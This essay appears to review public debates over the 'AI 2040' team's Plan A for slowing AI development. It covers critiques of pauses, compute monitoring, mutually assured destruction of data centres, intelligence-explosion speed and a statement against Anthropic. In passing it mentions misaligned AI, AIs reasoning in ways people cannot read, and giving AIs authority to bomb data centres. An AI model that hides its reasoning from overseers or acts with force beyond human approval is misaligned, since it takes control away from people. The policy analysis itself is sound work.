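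The first two objections rightly address whether governments would adopt the treaty and how well it would go if they did. But MacAskill raised neither question about the work he preferred, which he mentioned in the same sentence without criticism. Companies might ignore governance proposals, for example, and better alignment methods might encourage them to go faster. His point about competitors catching up also counts against any plan in which the leader slows down, including a race-to-align plan that uses its lead to work on safety. A short review of someone else's book needn't fully defend the reviewer's own strategy, but criticising only the treaty doesn't show that it has more flaws.

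Alexander's longer review gave the alternative more attention, and at least showed readers that both options have critics. He compared the treaty with the milder mix of research and regulation that most people in AI safety prefer, and reported that Yudkowsky and Soares thought this mix was like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid.

The book is uneven in the other direction, with two chapters on why alignment is hard and why the companies' efforts are inadequate, and one on shutting AI development down. That is reasonable for authors who think the present course is almost certain to kill everyone, since even a treaty that was unlikely to succeed would then be worth trying. It is less persuasive to a reader who puts the risk at 20% and needs to know how much a treaty would reduce it.

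### Séb Krier and the *AI 2040* team

The most detailed exchange so far began when Séb Krier, who works on advanced AI policy at Google DeepMind, published nine objections to Plan A. The plan's team replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, quoting him at length and accusing him of seriously mischaracterising the proposal.

Some of the accusations of misrepresentation are correct. Krier wrote that the team considered the lack of a world planner for AI a fundamental problem with the status quo, but they had mentioned it only as a constraint on any deal. He also said they thought all the profits from AI would go to the companies developing it, but they expect chip makers to do very well too.

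Other items on the team's list of false representations are disagreements. Krier thought Plan A settled too much in advance and left little room for trial and error. The team called this the exact opposite of the truth, because the plan would give the world ten more years to experiment. They may be right, but Krier was predicting how the plan would work, and even a careful reader can get that wrong. One reader asked the team to separate the misrepresentations from the disagreements. A team member replied that all the quotations still seemed misleading to some degree, and that he was too busy to go through them again.

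The team then treated Krier similarly. In the comments, the same team member suggested that the central disagreement was whether superintelligence was real, and that Krier didn't believe in it. Krier had anticipated this, writing that his view was about whether AI would have to arrive as a single entity with drives of its own, not about how capable it would become. The team's evidence was that he doubted the economy would grow by 50% in 2032, but as another reader pointed out, a person can expect superintelligence and still think that factories, laws and customers will take time to adjust. The team member admitted to not understanding Krier's views very well.

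Several of the smaller disputes are easier to settle.

| Krier's objection | The team's reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing at GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have left researchers far worse off | Plan A pauses only near the most capable AI that people can control | The objection counts against an early halt, not against Plan A |
| A heavy tax on AI persuasion is absurd | The team dislikes this part too and wants a better idea | Krier is right, but AI persuasion would be a problem without Plan A as well |
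| Chinese regulators will not work in public view | China is losing the race, so it will want a deal | The reply explains why China might sign, not why it would become open |
| Companies that must publish their algorithms will invent fewer | That is intended, because nobody can un-invent a dangerous algorithm | Both expect the same effect and disagree about whether it is good |
| Audits and many of the plan's other safeguards already exist | That makes the plan easier to carry out | The team is right, though it also shows that some safeguards can arrive without an emergency |

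Krier's most serious objection is about government power. Plan A would put monitoring devices on data centre networks and shut down most of the computing power used for training. He argued that the inspection system was designed to catch countries that broke the deal, not governments that abused it, and that states have committed far worse horrors than companies.

The team replied that an American president can already take control of a company under emergency production law or block a model with export controls. They added that the monitoring would spread power by letting the public and other countries see what the US government can see today. The reply is incomplete because, as a reader noted, a president who tries such things now faces political backlash and might lose in court, while Plan A would make some of these powers routine. The team later conceded that the plan involves governments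 more than the status quo does, and that this is a downside for anyone who expects them to misuse the power.

Krier prefers to muddle through by trial and error, with special precautions for a few risks such as biological weapons. His objection about power also applies to his own plan. If AI becomes as useful for surveillance as he fears, governments will want it with or without a treaty, and muddling through has no special protection against them. Muddling through also depends on mistakes being small enough to correct. The team expects a race to allow a few months at most for trying different approaches to alignment, compared with ten years under Plan A. Krier thinks there will be more time because he expects no sudden leap, and the two sides can't settle whether muddling through would work until they resolve that disagreement.

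The team was also too quick to say that Krier was in practice advocating something like Plan D. He might well reject that label, because he had written that carefully designed regulation can be effective and desirable.

A later exchange in the comments went better, because a team member volunteered a correction that strengthened a reader's case against the team. The team had argued that outsiders could check an AI more easily from its training code and data than from its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The reader preferred the weights, because researchers have more tools for studying them. The team member replied that the original argument had been somewhat misleading, since most of the training data would be in a closed database that only AIs could fully audit.

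### Authoritarianism and agreed triggers

The technology writer Ramez Naam made an objection similar to Krier's but paid more attention to the plan's contents. Mowshowitz credits him with listing its actual restrictions and recognising the good intentions behind it. Naam thought the restrictions violated the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and limit government searches. Mowshowitz replied that Naam was comparing Plan A with a world that develops AI at full speed without anything going badly wrong. If Naam did make that comparison, his objection fails the baseline test.

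Naam had also said that he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could improve very fast, escape control and want to do harm. Mowshowitz did not believe that Naam could be both sincere and self-aware in saying this, and predicted that people who ask for such evidence would demand more once they got it. Some might, but a critic who names a condition has met the fifth test, and dismissing that condition gives other critics no reason to name theirs.

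In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander points out that an H100 chip costs $40,000, so phones and ordinary laptops don't contain one and wouldn't need a licence. This answers the fear of government control over personal devices, but not Krier's worry about what governments could do with their access to the data centres.

Vitalik Buterin suggested that the two sides agree in advance on triggers for reconsidering a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or a devastating pandemic. Both sides could accept, because people who fear AI expect the triggers to occur and people who think the danger is exaggerated expect that they never will. The proposal treats both sides alike and resembles the conditional pause of 2023. Mowshowitz liked it in theory but asked who would make and honour such an agreement, since developers have already rushed past several supposed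 red lines. The same question applies to Plan A.

He was less even-handed in summarising the objections to Plan A. He noted that some people thought it too fast and others too slow, and took this as a sign that the scenario was doing something right. This is weak evidence, because a bad compromise would also draw complaints from both sides.

### Plan A against a shutdown

According to Mowshowitz, Nate Soares called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he had ever seen, but expected Plan A itself to fail because people working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. Soares thought the honest answer would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He would still accept an attempt at Plan A because it might lead to a shutdown, which he thought "has a shot".

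Soares worries about relying on powerful AIs for alignment research and about leaders ignoring warnings, but a shutdown avoids only the first problem. If governments halt development, nobody has to rely on such AIs for this research, so there is less danger of trusting their mistakes. But leaders who ignore a warning in the middle of Plan A could also ignore a warning in the fifteenth year of a halt that it is still too early to resume. A halt does have the advantage that continuing it requires no new decision, whereas Plan A needs regulators to keep deciding correctly what is safe to build. Soares would make a stronger case if he said how long he expects a halt to last and how likely "a shot" is.

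*A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the *AI 2040* team's judgement that even a well-implemented shutdown would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so", but by the team's own estimates the same objection applies to Plan A. Lifland, who makes the argument more carefully, gives a deal like Plan A a roughly 35–40% chance of dissolving or becoming badly impaired within five years, though he is very uncertain. He argues that if the deal collapsed after three years, the countries would already have used improved AIs for alignment research, whereas a collapsed shutdown would leave them with much less of that research. He also guesses that a shutdown would be more likely to collapse, because better AIs could help stabilise a deal, but he isn't confident because they could also destabilise one.

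Lifland's figures weaken the argument. The team puts the chance that the deal collapses within ten years at about 48%. The middle of Lifland's range for five years is 37.5%, so more than three quarters of those collapses would happen in the first five years. Plan A needs about five years to reach AIs as capable as top human experts. In most cases where the deal failed early, the countries would therefore have had little or no use of the AIs that are supposed to make Plan A better than a shutdown, though they would still have had the weaker AIs developed on the way.

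Lifland grants that the shutdown's first stage is simpler and harder to get wrong, and that Plan A has a greater chance of catastrophe from a misjudgement about what is safe. If a deal were very unlikely to break down, he would consider the two plans close, and the shutdown might be better. His preferred version of the shutdown would halt progress for at least three to five years, then resume it more slowly than Plan A would. He disagrees fairly little with someone who wants a halt of that length.

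Other defenders of Plan A have been less careful. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a reader asks why campaigners don't use the growing momentum for a shutdown, and gets the reply that a deal against all AI progress can't last for millennia. But most supporters of a shutdown want it to last only until people can build superintelligence safely.

Another reader suggested making a collapse less dangerous by having governments destroy many existing AI chips, along with the factories and specialised machines that make them, so that no country could quickly restart the race. A member of the *AI 2040* team answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better. His main worry was that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then have a much bigger advantage, because nobody else would have many. The suggestion addresses the team's main objection to a shutdown, and its supporters can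 now work on the new problem he raised.

### Stored-up computing power

Tom Davidson raised the opposite worry, that Plan A might make a collapse worse. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wooden buildings from which to study it. Plan A restricts software improvements while countries keep building data centres. If the deal failed, somebody could use that hardware to produce superintelligence very quickly.

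On Davidson's reading, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The team estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. A collapse in 2033 would come after two tenfold increases, so the explosion would be about 25 times as fast and take about two weeks instead of a year. By 2040 there would have been four tenfold increases, making it about 625 times as fast, and it would take less than a day.

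A reader of the forum version, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, replied that some experiments take a week to give a result however many chips a project has. That is a good reason to doubt the last figure, a year of progress in a day. But even if that progress took a few weeks, other governments might not have time to notice and respond.

Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction for protection. America would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, where America could do the same. Each country's chips would also need regular electronic permission from the other to keep running. Davidson doubts that governments would detect cheating quickly enough, or destroy the data centres before the cheater could defend them.

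His greatest doubt is whether a country would choose to attack when the other cheats. Nuclear deterrence gives each country a reason not to attack, because the other would strike back. Plan A requires a country to attack a cheater even though it will lose its own data centres as a result and might fall further behind. In the scenario, America has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. Each also keeps some chips in storage, safe from attack, and America has 80% of these to China's 8%. If both sides destroyed everything else, China would go from a little over half of America's computing power to a tenth of it. Chinese leaders would have to be very frightened of misaligned AI to accept that.

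Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and data centres and let software improve slowly, but he points out two problems with it. Improved software might produce AIs that reason in ways people can't read, while larger models could keep reasoning in plain language. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. He isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start with software because governments could switch to building data centres later but would hate to destroy ones they had already built.

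His objection also applies to his own plan, in a different form. If a deal to limit hardware broke down after ten years, countries would have ten years of better algorithms, which bombing could not remove. They would still need time to build the data centres, so his plan probably leaves less potential for a sudden surge in AI progress. One of his possible repairs to Plan A is much more doubtful. He suggests programming highly reliable AIs to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would require people to trust AIs with military force, perhaps before the alignment research was finished.

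Other critics who borrow Davidson's objection to Plan A's stored-up computing power have a reason to prefer a limit on hardware, but not to prefer the race. Racing companies are also building data centres as fast as they can, without a treaty under which the data centres might be destroyed.

Davidson says that how much the problem matters depends on how dangerous the present course already is. If it is 99% likely to kill everyone, making the last stage faster can't add much risk. If the risk is 10%, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could make things much worse. He is still sympathetic to the plan overall, and he had raised the problem with the team when they asked for comments on a draft.

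The team has been similarly open about what its answer depends on. *A short summary of AI 2040* reports Thomas Larsen's argument that building the data centres is a good idea only if fast progress has large benefits and both the inspections and the threat of destruction are reliable. Davidson and others can test these conditions, although the reliability of the threat would be hard to test before somebody cheated.

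### An invented opponent

Alexander's *Every Debate on Pausing AI* (2026) presents Manheim's earlier complaint as a dialogue. A supporter wants the US and China to pause together, with each able to check the other's compliance. The opponent keeps replying that America would be foolish to stop while China carried on. The supporter acknowledges good reasons to worry about a joint pause, including secret cheating, and offers to discuss them, but the opponent goes back to attacking a unilateral pause.

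Many readers called this a straw man. Others said they had seen real debates go much the same way, and one named two prominent opponents of a pause, the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Both groups could be right, because even if a bad argument is common, it can be unfair to present it as an opponent's only argument.

Some readers defended the piece because the supporter raises better objections and answers them. But the supporter also decides when each objection has been answered, so the better opponents never get to reply. One reader supplied a missing reply, that governments can't simply choose a joint pause because they have to ask others, who may refuse. The opponent could then reasonably ask whether the supporter would pause anyway. Someone who has said that building superintelligence will kill everyone might find it hard to say no.

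That explains why the subject keeps coming back, though it doesn't excuse attacking a proposal the other side has rejected. A supporter could settle it by saying what America should do after a refusal. The opponent, similarly, needs to say whether he would support a joint pause with good inspections. If he wouldn't, China isn't his main objection, and if he would, he and the supporter should be discussing inspections.

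Alexander holds himself to a fairer standard in *Introducing Plan A*. He writes that he is wrong about everything if the world is only heading for a few impressive AI inventions in the 2040s.

### The statement against Anthropic

Most of these disputes are about untried plans, but in November 2026 critics challenged a company that is carrying one out. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

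The organisers mainly accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They also cite the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. Both criticisms are largely accurate, and the second applies a fair standard because Anthropic wrote the promise itself.

The statement is less useful for comparing plans, because "not safe" could mean less safe than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or that no company racing to build superintelligence is safe. An engineer choosing between employers would need to know which. If no leading company is safe, a customer who leaves Anthropic for a competitor may make things worse. People can also sign the statement without agreeing on what the company should do. A safety researcher may want Anthropic to stop, while someone who wants faster progress may only want it to stop warning people.

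Anthropic usually answers the charge of racing by arguing that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. If this argument justifies Anthropic in continuing, it also justifies any other company that believes it is more careful than its rivals, as most companies probably do.

The signatories could make their criticism easier to answer by listing what a company must do to count as safe and grading all the leading developers against that list.
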